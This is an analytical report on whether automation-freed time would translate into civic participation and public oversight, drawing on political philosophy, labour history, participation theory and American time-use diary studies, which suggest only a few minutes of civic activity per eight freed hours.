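# Does more free time produce more civic participation and public oversight?

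## The claim, and what would have to be true

Civic life takes time. People have to attend planning meetings, read school accounts, run residents' associations and learn about candidates before they vote, and most of those who might do these things have jobs. For about two centuries, reformers have argued that shorter working hours would make better citizens. Automation has revived the argument. If machines do more of the work, people could spend some of the time they gain on public affairs, including watching those who hold power.

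### Half a day for public work

Lisa Herzog, a political philosopher at the University of Groningen, makes the claim in *Time is Political* (2025), an essay on the blog of the American Philosophical Association. She notes that philosophers of justice such as Julie Rose have argued that people need free time, some of it at the same hours as other people's, to use their freedoms at all. Freedom of assembly, for example, is worth little to someone who never has time to attend a meeting. "Post-work" writers want to cut paid hours without cutting wages, but many of them do not ask what people would do with the extra time. Herzog thinks democracy depends on what they would do with it. Even voting takes hours if voters are to inform themselves and discuss a question until they have a settled view, and she attributes many of democracy's current problems to citizens' lack of time or energy for this.

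She proposes that, if productivity gains from robots and AI made a four-day week possible, workers could spend half of the freed day on "public work", meaning voluntary activity in neighbourhoods, around children's schools, in professional associations or in religious communities. She hopes this would reduce loneliness and rebuild the associations that once connected their members to national politics. Time is only one part of her programme. In *The Democratic Marketplace* (2025), she argues for bringing democratic principles into the economy generally, and a summary on the academic blog Crooked Timber (2025) lists "a different policy of time" beside workplace democracy and lower inequality.

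In her essay, Herzog answers two objections. The first is that governments would use volunteers to replace public services they no longer want to fund. She accepts the risk, but points to Albert Dzur's case studies of professionals and citizens working together, in fields from journalism to medical ethics. The second is that people would spend the extra day on "mindless online entertainment". She replies that disillusionment with digital life is growing, that loyalty to peers can motivate people as it does in a sports team, and that many would find a meaning in public work that their jobs lack. She adds that towns could lend rooms, and subsidies could favour groups that mix classes, religions or parties. These are reasons to think people might take part, not evidence that people with more time have done so. In proposing rooms and subsidies, she also implicitly concedes that time alone may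 not be enough.

### An old hope

In the fourth century BC, Aristotle imagined automation in the *Politics*. If shuttles could weave by themselves, he wrote, master craftsmen would need no servants and masters would need no slaves. He also observed that masters who could leave the household to a steward took up philosophy or politics, while farmers who lived by their own labour had no leisure and went to the assembly only when they had to. In the large democracies of his day, the poor did take part, because the city paid them, and he thought they had more leisure for politics than the rich, who had property to look after. He disapproved of the result. This pay complicates using Aristotle to support the modern claim, because a citizen who is paid to sit in court is not giving up spare time to do it.

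American workers took up the argument in the 1820s. The encyclopedia article *Ten-Hour Day Movement* recounts that William Heighton, writing as "An Unlettered Mechanic", argued in Philadelphia in 1827 that working men needed shorter hours to learn about public affairs and so be good citizens. A. H. Wood, Seth Luther and Levi Abell argued for shorter hours on behalf of Boston's carpenters, masons and stone cutters in the *Ten-Hour Circular* (1835). They wrote that the workers' duties as citizens forbade them to sell more than ten hours' work a day, and that the existing system left a man wanting only to eat and sleep. Employers objected that the men would spend their leisure drinking. The three writers replied that overwork caused more drunkenness than anything else, and that no employer had ever worried about the men's morals during the three or four winter months when hundreds of them had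 no work. Herzog's imagined critic raises a similar objection, expecting people to spend the free day on screens.

By 1866 the demand was for an eight-hour day. In *Instructions for the Delegates of the Provisional General Council*, Marx wanted a legal limit partly to restore workers' health and partly to make "social and political action" possible. About 350,000 Americans struck for the eight-hour day in May 1886, and some 185,000 won it temporarily, according to the Encyclopedia of Milwaukee's *Eight-Hour Movement*. Their slogan included "eight hours for what we will". But labour leaders also told workers that shorter hours would create jobs and raise pay, according to Good Good Good's *Labor Day's 'radical roots' show the power and potential of organized labor*, so the strikes are poor evidence of how many people wanted the time for politics.

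In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), the economist John Maynard Keynes predicted that within a century people in advanced economies would be four to eight times richer and might work fifteen hours a week. He did not discuss how this would affect politics. He viewed the prospect with some dread, because he thought most of the rich who had "no associations or duties or ties" had already made disastrous use of their leisure. His forecast of income has been far more accurate than his forecast of hours. According to a Project Syndicate commentary from the early 2010s, developed countries were about as rich as he had expected, but people in work still averaged about forty hours a week, and that average had not fallen since the early 1980s.

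### Coaching a team and questioning a budget

These writers meant different things by leisure and by citizenship, and the evidence is hard to interpret without fixed definitions. Free time is what remains of the day after paid work, necessary household work, care for others, and personal care such as sleeping and washing. Freed time is the time a person gains when their paid hours fall, however they use it. A father who drops to four days a week and spends the fifth looking after a toddler has gained eight hours of freed time and perhaps one of free time. The conversion share is the fraction of each freed hour that goes to a given use. For example, if television takes twenty minutes of every freed hour, its conversion share is one third.

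Civic participation is unpaid activity on shared or public matters, such as volunteering, running associations, voting, attending meetings and writing to officials. Political participation is the part that aims to influence government or public decisions. Public oversight is more demanding because ordinary people have to find out what a powerful body is doing, judge it, and be able to impose consequences. The body may be a town council, a police force or a company that builds AI systems.

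Suppose a woman coaches a children's football team on Saturday mornings. That is civic participation, and it benefits the town, but it holds nobody to account. When the council plans to close the pitch and she speaks against the plan at a meeting, she is participating politically. If she then reads the council's accounts, finds that money approved for parks was spent on a car park, and questions the responsible councillor about it in front of voters who can remove him, she is exercising oversight. If she had found the same entry but had no one to take it to, she would only have been well informed. Some places give residents an established way to take part in public decisions, which researchers call a participatory institution. Examples include a town meeting, a participatory budget in which residents decide part of the spending, and a citizens' assembly whose members are chosen by lottery.

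Most of Herzog's examples are, like coaching football, community service rather than politics. In 1835 the Boston committee reminded the city's property owners of another such service, the mechanics' work crewing the fire engines. Herzog connects this kind of service to politics through the associations themselves, which would draw members into larger questions. They may, but that is a further claim and needs its own evidence.

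### From a saved hour to a changed decision

The hope about oversight depends on five steps. Automation has to cut paid hours, those hours have to become free time, some of the free time has to go to civic participation, some of that participation has to be oversight, and the oversight has to have an effect. Only a fraction gets through each step, so the fractions multiply. The example below uses invented fractions and assumes that automation saves each worker ten hours of labour a week.

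| Step | Invented fraction | What remains each week |
|---|---|---|
| Paid hours fall, instead of output rising | 1/2 | 5 hours |
| The hours become free time, instead of housework, care or a second job | 4/5 | 4 hours |
| Free time becomes civic participation | 1/20 | 12 minutes |
| Civic participation is oversight | 1/10 | 72 seconds |
| Oversight has an effect | 1/4 | 18 seconds |

None of these fractions looks absurd, but together they reduce ten hours to eighteen seconds. The loss would still be large if the two small fractions in the middle were bigger, since five steps that each pass on half would leave about 3 percent. Herzog's half-day amounts to a conversion share of one half for public work, ten times the share in the table, but she proposes it as a goal for citizens and doesn't predict that they will reach it.

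Eighteen seconds a week from each of 100 million workers adds up to 500,000 hours, the working time of 12,500 full-time staff. But the time would not be spread evenly, because eighteen seconds is too short to oversee a council. An average of 72 seconds could mean that one person in 200 gives four hours a week and everyone else gives none, and the results would then depend heavily on who those few people are. Effects also need not be proportional to hours, since one resident who finds a fraud may achieve more than a hundred who attend meetings. The arithmetic is useful for showing where the hope could fail, but much less useful for estimating how much oversight a society would get.

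The economist Daron Acemoglu has argued that good jobs themselves foster civic and political participation, so a society that cut paid work might lose some of the participation it already had. Spencer (2024), in *AI, automation and the lightening of work*, reports this argument but replies that people may come to find self-worth and a place in society through other activities once work takes up less of their lives. Spencer wants AI to shorten hours as well as improve jobs.

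The philosopher Adrian Johnston argues in *A coming age of leisure is a dangerous myth* that AI may take people's jobs without giving them leisure, because true leisure has to be shaped by something other than the forces that shape work and profit. On this view, technology companies depend on controlling what people do outside work, and users who think they are amusing themselves are producing content, attention and training data for someone else. The disagreement is partly about definitions. An evening of scrolling counts as free time under the definition above, but Johnston would deny that it is free. The rest is a prediction about how people will spend their hours outside work, which researchers can check.

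Early evidence favours those who doubt that AI will shorten paid hours. In *AI and the Extended Workday*, Jiang, Park and colleagues (2025) used Americans' time diaries from 2004 to 2023 and found that greater exposure to AI in an occupation was associated with longer work and less leisure, particularly leisure away from screens. They point to AI's effect on productivity and to easier monitoring by employers. An earlier version of the paper reports a stronger effect where workers have little bargaining power. Xingqi Maggie Ye and Aruna Ranganathan observed employees at a 200-person American technology company for eight months and saw them take on more tasks and spread work over more of the day, according to Laura Counts of UC Berkeley Haas. But in South Korea, Suh and Oh (2026) found in *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* that AI reduced working time by 3.8 percent, or about an hour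 and a half in a forty-hour week. Workers took the gain mainly as leisure on the job, which is of little use to someone who wants to attend a council meeting.

All three studies look at AI as an aid within existing jobs, and the American records stop about a year after ChatGPT's release. The studies suggest that working hours do not shrink by themselves. Whether a law, a union agreement or the disappearance of the job would shrink them is a separate question.

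### Four ways to release hours

The most popular route is a shorter working week at the same pay. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has proposed trials of a 32-hour week with output held constant, according to the plan quoted in NDTV's *OpenAI Proposes Four-Day Workweek To Harness AI Productivity Gains*. Under the plan, employers would then turn the reclaimed hours into a permanently shorter week, paid leave that workers can bank, or both. The choice matters for civic life because a free Friday suits a committee that meets every month, while three extra weeks of holiday probably do not. The shorter week has precedents in the laws and agreements that have cut working hours since the nineteenth century.

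Automation could also let people retire earlier, and millions of people already retire every year, many at an age set by pension rules. It could also destroy jobs, which Keynes called technological unemployment and expected to pass. Factory closures and recessions are the precedents for this. Or people could receive a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone without conditions. According to Spencer, Acemoglu and his co-author Simon Johnson call that idea "defeatist" because it accepts a future with less work as inevitable. Cash trials and lottery wins are partial precedents for it.

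The same amount of free time comes with different circumstances depending on how people get it. People on a four-day week keep their wage and their colleagues. Retirement frees the whole week, but for older people, and usually with a pension. Redundancy also frees the whole week, but it takes away income and workplace ties. An unconditional payment lets recipients decide how much to work. A finding about pensioners is therefore weak evidence, on its own, about laid-off factory workers. Every precedent comes from a society in which most working-age adults still had jobs, so none shows what people would do if paid work shrank for nearly everyone at once.

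### How researchers test the steps

Jiang and colleagues used the American Time Use Survey, which collects *time diaries*, records of everything a person did in one day and how long each activity took. Diaries are more reliable than asking people how much they volunteer, because a respondent has to fit every activity into twenty-four hours. But diaries often miss civic activity because it is rare. Someone who volunteers every other Saturday has a one in fourteen chance of doing so on the diary day, so researchers need thousands of diaries and can be confident only about averages.

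Comparing part-time with full-time workers at a single moment cannot separate the effect of working fewer hours from differences between the people who choose each schedule. A *panel survey*, which interviews the same people year after year, can show whether a woman volunteers more after her hours fall. It cannot rule out that something else, such as a new baby, changed both her hours and her volunteering.

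Researchers get closer to cause and effect with a *natural experiment*, a change that affects some people and not others for reasons unrelated to their own choices. Herzog recounts that David Card studied minimum-wage laws in the 1990s, and that this kind of research found the laws did not destroy jobs as theory had predicted. According to a summary of the work by Jiang and colleagues, the study of AI and working hours treated the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 in a similar way, comparing how hours changed afterward in occupations with high and low exposure to AI. The comparison is sound only if hours in both groups would have changed by the same amount without the release.

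An *instrumental variable* is an outside factor that makes a change more likely without affecting the outcome in any other way. A study of retirement might need one because illness can make people stop work early and also keep them from volunteering. Reaching pension age makes retirement more likely whatever a person's health. Suppose that people just past pension age are 40 percentage points more likely to have retired than people just short of it, and 2 points more likely to volunteer. If pension age affects volunteering only through retirement, retiring raises volunteering by 2 divided by 0.40, or 5 percentage points. That figure applies to people who retire because they reach pension age, and perhaps not to those who would have retired anyway.

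The *standard deviation* measures how far people typically differ from the average, and expressing effects in standard deviations puts them on a common scale. An effect of 0.1 standard deviations is a tenth of that typical difference. On a bell-shaped measure, it would move someone from the middle of the population to above about 54 percent of it. Most individuals would not notice a shift that small, though it could matter across a whole electorate.

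## Theories of why time does or does not become participation

Whether people use extra free time for civic activity depends on why they don't take part now. In 1995, the political scientists Sidney Verba, Kay Lehman Schlozman and Henry Brady wrote that people don't take part "because they can't, because they don't want to, or because nobody asked". Extra time helps people who can't take part, if time is what they lack. It does nothing directly for people who find politics boring. People who gain free time by losing a job may also lose the colleagues who would have asked them to help.

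### Time, money and skills

Political scientists had long known that Americans of higher socioeconomic status (SES), meaning those with more education, higher incomes and better jobs, took a larger part in politics. *Beyond SES* (Brady, Verba and Schlozman, 1995) explained this pattern by the resources that status brings. Its "resource model" has three: time, money and civic skills, which are the communication and organising skills needed to chair a meeting or write a persuasive letter. People begin acquiring these skills when young and go on developing them at work, in organisations and in churches and synagogues. Using two-stage least squares, an instrumental-variables method, the paper found that resources had powerful effects on overall political activity, and that giving time, giving money and voting each required a different mix of them.

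On this model, an extra hour should help most with acts that take many hours, such as canvassing or serving on a school board. It should help less with voting, which takes little time, and not at all with donations unless people spend the hour earning. Rosenstone and Hansen point out in *The Political Logic of Political Participation* that people with money can also gain time for politics by hiring someone to clean, shop, cook and mind the children.

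An essay in The American Prospect by the same researchers drew on a survey that screened more than 15,000 Americans and interviewed 2,517 of them at length. It reported that free time was unrelated to income or other measures of status. Free time depended on whether people had a job, a working spouse or children, especially children below school age. Yet the poorest fifth were only three-fifths as likely to vote as the richest tenth, half as likely to contact an official and a tenth as likely to give money to a campaign. If rich and poor have about the same amount of free time, a lack of it cannot explain these gaps.

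Time is a more equal resource than money. Families with incomes above $125,000 made up 3 percent of the sample and gave 35 percent of the campaign money, but only 8 percent of the campaign hours. So if automation gave everyone more time and people spent some of it on politics, participation might become more equal as well as more common.

The evidence that people would spend extra free time on civic participation is weaker than the model would lead one to expect. The University of Michigan's *Women have as much free time as men for political activities* (1995) describes research by Nancy Burns, Schlozman and Verba on more than 2,500 Americans. Men and women each had about 6.5 free hours a day, but women were less likely to be politically active. The researchers concluded that free time did not seem critical to the decision to take part, and attributed the gap to women's shortage of money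 and civic skills. Free time also did not explain how many hours active people gave. Women who took part gave 4.8 hours in an active week and men 3.8. Among campaign volunteers, those with the lowest incomes gave about four hours a week more than those with the highest. However, these comparisons between groups cannot show what one person would do with an extra hour.

Newman, Johnson and Lown, in *The "Daily Grind"*, read the same research differently, as showing that people with more free time take part more. They also noticed that the 1995 measure combined all demands on time and left out commuting, so they looked at hours of work and travel separately, using a 2005 survey with 590 respondents in paid work. Their measure of participation combined nine items, from voting and signing petitions to working for a party. After they allowed for income, education and other differences, hours at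 work had no effect on participation, but commuting reduced it. People who travelled an hour or more to work scored about 12 points lower, on a scale of 0 to 100, than people who worked at home.

This is a serious problem for the idea that any freed hour is as good as another, though the test was weakest for time-consuming acts, where free time should matter most under the resource model. Only about 8 percent of respondents had worked for a party or action group, and a similar share for a candidate, so the scores depended heavily on quick acts such as displaying a badge. A sample of 590 could also miss a small effect.

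Newman and colleagues explain the result by "ego depletion", the theory that acts of will draw on a limited mental reserve, which a stressful journey uses up. But when 23 laboratories repeated a standard ego-depletion experiment in 2016, they found an effect close to zero. The finding about commuting doesn't depend on this explanation. It is a reason to prefer a four-day week, which removes one commute in five, to five slightly shorter days, which remove none.

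### Free at the same time

An hour of free time may also be of little use if nobody else is free then. Herzog takes this point from Julie Rose, who argues in *Free Time* (2016) that a fair share of free time must include hours when many other people are also free, because nobody can associate alone.

Rose considers three ways to provide free time. A basic income might let people work less, but one large enough to give everybody ample free time may be unaffordable. Giving all workers full control over their schedules would be impractical for many employers. She prefers a common rest period, modeled on laws that close shops on Sundays, that people could still choose to work through.

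Free time is more useful for meetings when people have it at the same time. Suppose each of the five members of a residents' committee gets one free weekday, chosen at random by their employer. The chance that all five get the same day is 1 in 625, and on any member's free day an average of 0.8 of the other four are also free. If the law gave everyone Friday off, the committee could meet every week. Many people already share some free time on evenings and weekends, so the gain from a common day off is smaller than in this example, and it is largest for people who work shifts. Noguchi and Lewis (2004), in *In Defense of Lazy*, a paper in favour of basic income, add that free time often comes in periods long enough for an errand but too short for a meeting.

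Public oversight complicates Rose's preference for shared free time. A resident who wants to inspect planning files or question an official needs the town hall to be open, so a free Friday doesn't help if the staff have it off too. Shared time suits associations and meetings, but staggered time may suit the solitary part of oversight, which is mostly reading.

### The price of an hour and the value of a vote

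The resource model asks what people are able to do. Economists have asked what they would gain by doing it. In *An Economic Theory of Democracy* (1957), Anthony Downs treated voters as people who weigh costs against benefits, and William Riker and Peter Ordeshook gave the idea its best-known form in 1968. The reward from voting, R, is

R = pB − C + D

where p is the probability that one vote decides the election, B is what the voter gains if the preferred candidate wins, C is the cost of voting, mostly in time, and D is the satisfaction of doing a duty or of expressing a view.

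Suppose a woman would be $2,000 better off under one of two candidates for mayor and has a 1 in 100,000 chance of casting the deciding vote, so pB is two cents. Voting takes an hour, which she values at $15, and doing her duty is worth $10 to her. R is then $0.02 − $15 + $10, or −$4.98, so she stays at home. If her employer introduces a four-day week and she has less to fit into each day, she may value an hour at only $8. R then rises to $2.02, and she votes.

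The shorter week lowered C and left p, B and D unchanged. This was enough to get her to vote only because her sense of duty had already brought her close. For a neighbour who feels no duty to vote, the lower C would still exceed pB by $7.98. A shorter week also may not lower C much, because C depends on what else she could do with the hour. If she would otherwise spend it with her children or watching a television series she loves, the hour can be worth as much to her as it was before.

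Becoming informed is even harder to justify than voting. Suppose she doesn't know which candidate is better and would need twenty hours with the city's accounts to find out. If she guesses, her vote is worth nothing on average, because a deciding vote would be as likely to do harm as good. The reading would raise its value to two cents, but would take time worth $300 at the old price and $160 at the new one. It would be worthwhile only if she valued an hour at a tenth of a cent or less. Downs concluded that most voters have good reason to stay uninformed, an argument now called *rational ignorance*. Duty is also a weaker motive here, since many people feel they ought to vote but few feel they ought to read municipal accounts.

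*Voting as a Rational Choice* (2007), by Aaron Edlin, Andrew Gelman and Noah Kaplan, replies to this kind of argument that many voters care about other people and that an election affects a great many of them. If the better candidate would also make 100,000 other residents $2,000 better off each, and the woman values a dollar to a stranger at one cent to herself, then B is about $2 million and pB about $20. Two hours of reading would cost her $30 before the shorter week and $16 after it, so the shorter week would now make the reading worthwhile. Twenty hours would still cost far more than $20. More free time could therefore produce somewhat better-informed voting among public-spirited people, though probably not much close scrutiny.

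Mancur Olson found a similar problem in groups. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), he argued that people who share an interest often fail to act on it because each can benefit from the others' efforts without contributing, which is called *free riding*. Suppose a padded contract costs a town of 5,000 households $500,000, or $100 each, and a resident could prove the padding with sixty hours of work. If the resident values their time at $15 an hour, the work costs them $900, and at $8 an hour it costs $480. Either amount is far less than the town would recover, but the resident's household would get back only $100, and would get it even if someone else did the work. A purely self-interested resident would start only if they valued their time at less than $1.67 an hour.

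Olson expected such work to get done where one member of a group has an unusually large stake, or where contributors get something that others do not, which he called a selective incentive. A contractor who lost the bid has such a stake. Coaching football offers selective incentives, because the coach spends time with friends and sees their own child play. Olson's argument therefore implies that people will use freed hours for coaching long before they use them to check the parks budget. Herzog's hope that loyalty to peers will draw people in relies on the same incentives, and it is more plausible for neighbourhood activities than for auditing a council.

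These theories explain why people don't take part better than why they do. Seventy percent of the workers whom Newman and colleagues studied said that they had voted in 2004. Almost nobody would vote for two cents, so duty, habit and enjoyment must account for most of that turnout. But if a researcher infers D from the fact that people voted, the formula can fit any level of turnout and therefore doesn't predict it. The formula is more useful for predicting changes. If only the cost of time falls, the response should come mainly from people who were already close to taking part.

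### Work as a school for politics

Paid work uses up time, as both approaches so far assume, but it may also teach people to participate. In *Participation and Democratic Theory* (1970), the political theorist Carole Pateman argued that people learn to take part by taking part, so workers with a real say in how their workplace runs acquire *political efficacy*, the belief that their own actions can make a difference. They then carry this belief into public life, an effect researchers call *spillover*. The argument concerns workers' authority more than their hours. By Pateman's reasoning, someone who takes orders all day would lose little practice in self-government by working four days a week instead of five.

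In a broader version of the resource model, ordinary jobs teach civic skills and expose people to requests to take part. Someone who runs meetings at work can run one for a residents' association, and colleagues ask each other to sign petitions, donate and attend events. *Unequal at the Starting Line* (Verba, Burns and Schlozman, 2003) tested both channels by predicting how many kinds of political act people had performed, measured on an eight-point scale with an average of 2.11. Practising civic skills and receiving requests were each associated with more activity, even among people with similar education, family income and exposure to politics at home as teenagers. In a separate analysis of people in work, those with longer hours were slightly more active than those with shorter hours. Gallup's surveys of volunteering also suggest that being asked is important.

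This is fairly good evidence that skills and requests matter, but weaker evidence that work supplies them, because Verba and colleagues combined the skills and requests that people get at work with those they get in clubs and religious institutions. Confident people may also seek out jobs that involve meetings, and may attract more requests wherever they go. Practising skills also differs from having authority, so the result bears only indirectly on Pateman's argument. A panel survey of workers who gain or lose a say in their workplace would be a stronger test.

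If work does teach civic skills, it teaches them unequally. The University of Michigan release reports that workplaces produce more of these skills on average than religious institutions do, and that men gain more of them than women because of the jobs they hold. According to the essay in The American Prospect, an American blue-collar worker is more likely to practise such skills in church than in a union, largely because so few belong to unions. A warehouse worker whose job disappears may therefore lose few chances to practise civic skills, while a departmental manager may lose many. Contacts probably fade faster than skills. A retired manager can still chair a meeting, but former colleagues may stop asking them to take part.

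### Do paid and voluntary work compete?

These arguments lead to two opposite hypotheses. Under *substitution*, paid and voluntary work compete for the same hours, so people who do less paid work do more voluntary work. Under *complementarity*, the two rise and fall together, because jobs supply skills, contacts and invitations to take part.

Noguchi and Lewis expected paid work and volunteering to compete for people's time, and a survey of about 29,700 Americans in 2000 partly supported this. Part-time workers volunteered 2.6 more times a year than full-time workers with similar income, education, health and family circumstances. But unemployed people, who had more free time than either group, volunteered about as often as full-time workers and scored lower on an index of group involvement.

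Robert Putnam's *Bowling Alone* (2000) gives figures on how many more club meetings American women attended each year than the average man did.

| | By choice | By necessity |
|---|---|---|
| Full-time job | 1.4 | 0.7 |
| Part-time job | 3.2 | 2.1 |
| Homemaker | 2.7 | 1.8 |

Part-time workers attended most in both columns. Each hypothesis may hold over part of the range of working hours. People who cut a long week may have more time for clubs, while people who leave work altogether may lose some of the contacts that drew them in. Choice mattered too, as women who had the arrangement they wanted went to about one more meeting a year than women who did not.

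The differences are small compared with the extra free time. Among women who had chosen their hours, part-timers went to 1.8 more meetings than full-timers. If a meeting lasts two hours and a part-timer works twenty fewer hours a week for 48 weeks, the extra meetings take 3.6 of 960 hours, a conversion share below half a percent. Counting other civic activities would raise the share, though perhaps not to the one hour in twenty assumed in the first section's invented example.

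Even this comparison may overstate the effect of free time, because women who choose part-time work may be keener on clubs to begin with. Selection can also make the effect look smaller than it is. Putnam found that people who worked longer hours were often more active in civic life, but he doubted that the hours caused it. He thought that people who keep busy at work also keep busy everywhere else. If so, surveys that seem to show complementarity are weak evidence of what a given person would do after a cut in hours.

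The unemployed also face money worries, which Putnam associated with less volunteering, less time with friends and less interest in politics. Researchers in the 1930s described a similar withdrawal in Marienthal, an Austrian village that had lost its factory. Money worries could explain why people with the most free time are sometimes among the least active, even if work doesn't teach people skills they need to participate.

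The theories disagree most about retirement and job loss, which free up the most time but also cut people off from work. Giving people cash is the best test of whether money alone affects participation, provided they keep their jobs.

| Change | If time is the main constraint | If incentives are the main constraint | If work produces participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter week, same pay | More participation, especially in acts that take many hours and when others are free too | A little more from people already inclined to take part; hardly any more scrutiny of officials | Little change, because people keep their jobs and colleagues |
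| Retirement | A large rise | A modest rise, mostly in sociable activities | A gradual fall as contacts lapse |
| Job loss | A rise in giving time, a fall in giving money | Little change | A sharp fall, steepest for people whose jobs used civic skills |
| Cash payments | More donations; more time only if recipients work less or pay for help | Little change | No change for those who keep working; a fall for those who stop |

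## Time diaries: where freed hours go

The theories disagree about how much civic activity an extra free hour should produce. Researchers can use time diaries to estimate the share of freed time that goes to civic activity, though the diaries do not record why people take part or stay away.

### Seventeen minutes a day

Americans aged 15 and over averaged 5.16 hours a day of leisure and sports in 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *American Time Use Survey* (2026), which interviewed about 6,100 people by telephone about the previous day. Television took 2.61 hours, about half. Organizational, civic and religious activities took 0.28 hours, or 17 minutes. That average includes the 86 percent of people who did none of these activities on an average day; the rest spent about two hours on them.

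Very little of the 17 minutes is political. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Time spent in detailed primary activities and percent of the civilian population*, religion accounts for about eight minutes, volunteering for seven and travel for two. Time spent on "civic obligations and participation", a separate category, rounds to zero. One person in a thousand did anything in this category on an average day, equivalent to about six of the 6,100 diaries. If each participant spent two hours on it, the national average would be seven seconds a day. Some of that time would not be political, because the bureau's coding manual, the *ATUS 2025 Lexicon*, groups voting, zoning hearings and town hall meetings with jury duty, court appearances and meetings with a parole officer.

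The survey has no diaries for 30 September to 11 November 2025, a period that included election day, because of a government shutdown. The gap probably matters little, because if half of all adults spent thirty minutes voting once a year, the daily average would rise by only two and a half seconds.

A bigger problem is that coders file some civic activity under other headings. They count canvassing for a political party as volunteering and a homeowners' association meeting as a social event. If a resident reads the council's accounts at home, they probably code it as reading for personal interest or using a computer for leisure. The miscoded meetings cannot add much civic time, since all social events, including parties, take less than four minutes a day. But reading and leisure computing take about half an hour, and the published figures do not show how much of that concerns public affairs,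 so they reveal almost nothing about the public oversight people do alone.

### People without jobs, and days without work

The Bureau of Labor Statistics also compares people with and without jobs. The table below shows this comparison for adults with no children at home. Those without jobs spend 5.3 fewer hours a day on paid work, and the last column shows each difference between the two groups divided by those 5.3 hours.

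| Activity | Employed (hours a day) | Not employed (hours a day) | Share of the difference in paid work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid work | 5.44 | 0.13 | |
| Television | 2.22 | 4.23 | 38% |
| Household activities | 1.62 | 2.63 | 19% |
| Other leisure and sports | 2.31 | 3.09 | 15% |
| Sleep | 8.83 | 9.37 | 10% |
| Organizational, civic and religious activities | 0.18 | 0.39 | 4% |
| Volunteering alone (part of the line above) | 0.06 | 0.16 | 2% |

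People without jobs spend twice as long on civic and religious activities as people with jobs, but these activities take up only 4 percent of the difference in paid work time. Television takes up nearly ten times as much. The 4 percent probably overstates the effect of free time. Many people without jobs are retired, and Americans aged 65 to 74 average 0.46 hours a day of civic and religious activity, compared with 0.13 hours for those aged 25 to 34. Some of that gap may reflect the habits of an older, more religious generation. Illness has the opposite effect on the estimate, because it keeps some people from both working and volunteering.

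Comparing weekdays with weekends avoids part of this problem, because both involve the same population. On weekends and holidays, Americans do 3.15 hours less paid work than on weekdays. They spend 56 more minutes watching television, 55 sleeping, 29 socialising and 11 on religion. Volunteering averages about 7 minutes a day on both.

This weakens the case that a day off would produce volunteers, but a free Friday would differ from a Saturday because schools, charities and town halls are open on Fridays and need people then. Also, retired people may do much of the weekday volunteering, so workers could be volunteering more at weekends without changing the overall average.

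### What Americans did with the hours they lost

The recession that began in December 2007 cut working hours for reasons that had little to do with how people wanted to spend their time, and it hit some states much harder than others. *Time Use During Recessions* (Aguiar, Hurst and Karabarbounis, 2011) used these state differences to trace where the lost hours went, based on 76,203 diaries from people aged 18 to 65, covering 2003 to 2010.

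Leisure had been rising and housework falling for decades before the recession, so some of the changes seen during it would have happened anyway. This makes a simple before-and-after comparison misleading. Average paid work fell from 32.5 hours a week in 2006–08 to 30.4 in 2009–10, and by that comparison people seem to have spent about 80 percent of the lost hours on leisure and almost none on housework.

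To remove the national trend, the three economists compared changes across the fifty states and the District of Columbia. For each activity they estimated an equation that, in simplified form, is

ΔT = a − βΔW + controls + error

where ΔW is the change in a state's average weekly hours of paid work from one two-year period to the next, ΔT is the change in time spent on the activity, and a is the change common to all states in that period. The controls allow for changes in the age, education and family circumstances of the people sampled. The conversion share is β.

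Suppose paid work falls by three hours a week in Nevada and by one hour in Nebraska, while television rises by 40 minutes in Nevada and by 26 in Nebraska. Nevada lost two more hours of work than Nebraska and gained 14 more minutes of television, so β, the share of lost work time that goes to television, is 14 divided by 120, or about 12 percent. At that rate, lost work accounts for 21 of Nevada's 40 minutes and 7 of Nebraska's 26. The remaining 19 minutes in each state are the national trend. Because all activities together fill the week, the shares for activities other than paid work must add up to one.

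Aguiar, Hurst and Karabarbounis (2013) reported in the published version of *Time Use during the Great Recession* that home production (housework, shopping, repairs and care of other adults) absorbed roughly 30 percent of lost work hours. Leisure absorbed roughly 50 percent, most of it sleep and television. The study counts sleep as leisure, but this report's definition of free time does not. Excluding sleep, eating and personal care, leisure absorbed about 31 percent.

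Civic and religious activities together account for only 1.94 percent of the freed hours, according to the online appendix to *Time Use During the Great Recession*. The 2011 paper's introduction combines civic activity with education and health care, at around 12 percent for all three.

### Nine minutes from eight hours

If a four-day week freed eight hours, and people divided them as Americans divided the work hours they lost between 2003 and 2010, 1.94 percent of those 480 minutes would be about nine minutes. The table's figures for the other activities are calculated in the same way from the appendix's main estimates.

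| Use | Conversion share | Minutes from eight freed hours |
|---|---|---|
| Home production | 30.1% | 145 |
| Sleep | 21.4% | 103 |
| Hobbies, exercise, reading and other leisure | 14.5% | 69 |
| Television | 11.6% | 56 |
| Education | 5.9% | 28 |
| Socialising | 5.1% | 25 |
| Child care | 4.7% | 22 |
| Own medical care | 4.4% | 21 |
| Job search and informal paid work | 2.1% | 10 |
| Civic and religious activities | 1.9% | 9 |
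| Eating and personal care | −1.8% | −8 |

Under Herzog's proposal, people would spend half of the freed day, 240 minutes, on public work. The estimate is about one twenty-sixth of that. As a share of freed time, it is also about half the figure in the invented example in the first section, where five freed hours produced twelve minutes of civic participation.

The estimate is imprecise. Its standard error is 1.39 percentage points, so the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −0.8 to 4.7 percent, or from four minutes less civic activity to 22 minutes more. Different versions of the calculation give different shares, all far below half. In a series of checks, Aguiar and colleagues found shares between 0.8 and 2.2 percent, and one model that allows for links between successive periods gives 3.5 percent, or 17 minutes. In the 2011 paper, the share for the recession years alone was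 −1.5 percent.

One check in the 2011 paper comes closer to the case of a shorter working week. It includes only people who still had jobs, so the variation comes from changes in their hours rather than from job losses. The civic share was 2.4 percent, or about 12 minutes of every eight hours freed. The difference from nine minutes deserves little weight, but the result gives no sign that job losses were hiding a large civic response.

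The study's civic category covers only religion and volunteering, which makes the nine-minute increase harder to apply to politics. The researchers put voting, public hearings and meetings with officials under "obtaining goods and services", along with grocery shopping. In the 2025 diaries, religion and volunteering take about equal time. If they also shared the increase equally, volunteering would gain less than five minutes a week.

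The increase is small, but not trivial compared with what people already do. The people in the study averaged two hours a week of civic and religious activity and nearly 32 hours of paid work. On these figures, a 10 percent fall in paid work goes with a rise of about 3 percent in civic and religious time, but only 1.5 percent in leisure. Nine minutes a week from each of 100 million workers would total 15 million hours, the weekly working time of 375,000 full-time staff. Since people who do anything civic or religious on a given day spend about two hours on it, a nine-minute average could also mean that one worker in thirteen takes on a weekly commitment while the other twelve do nothing new.

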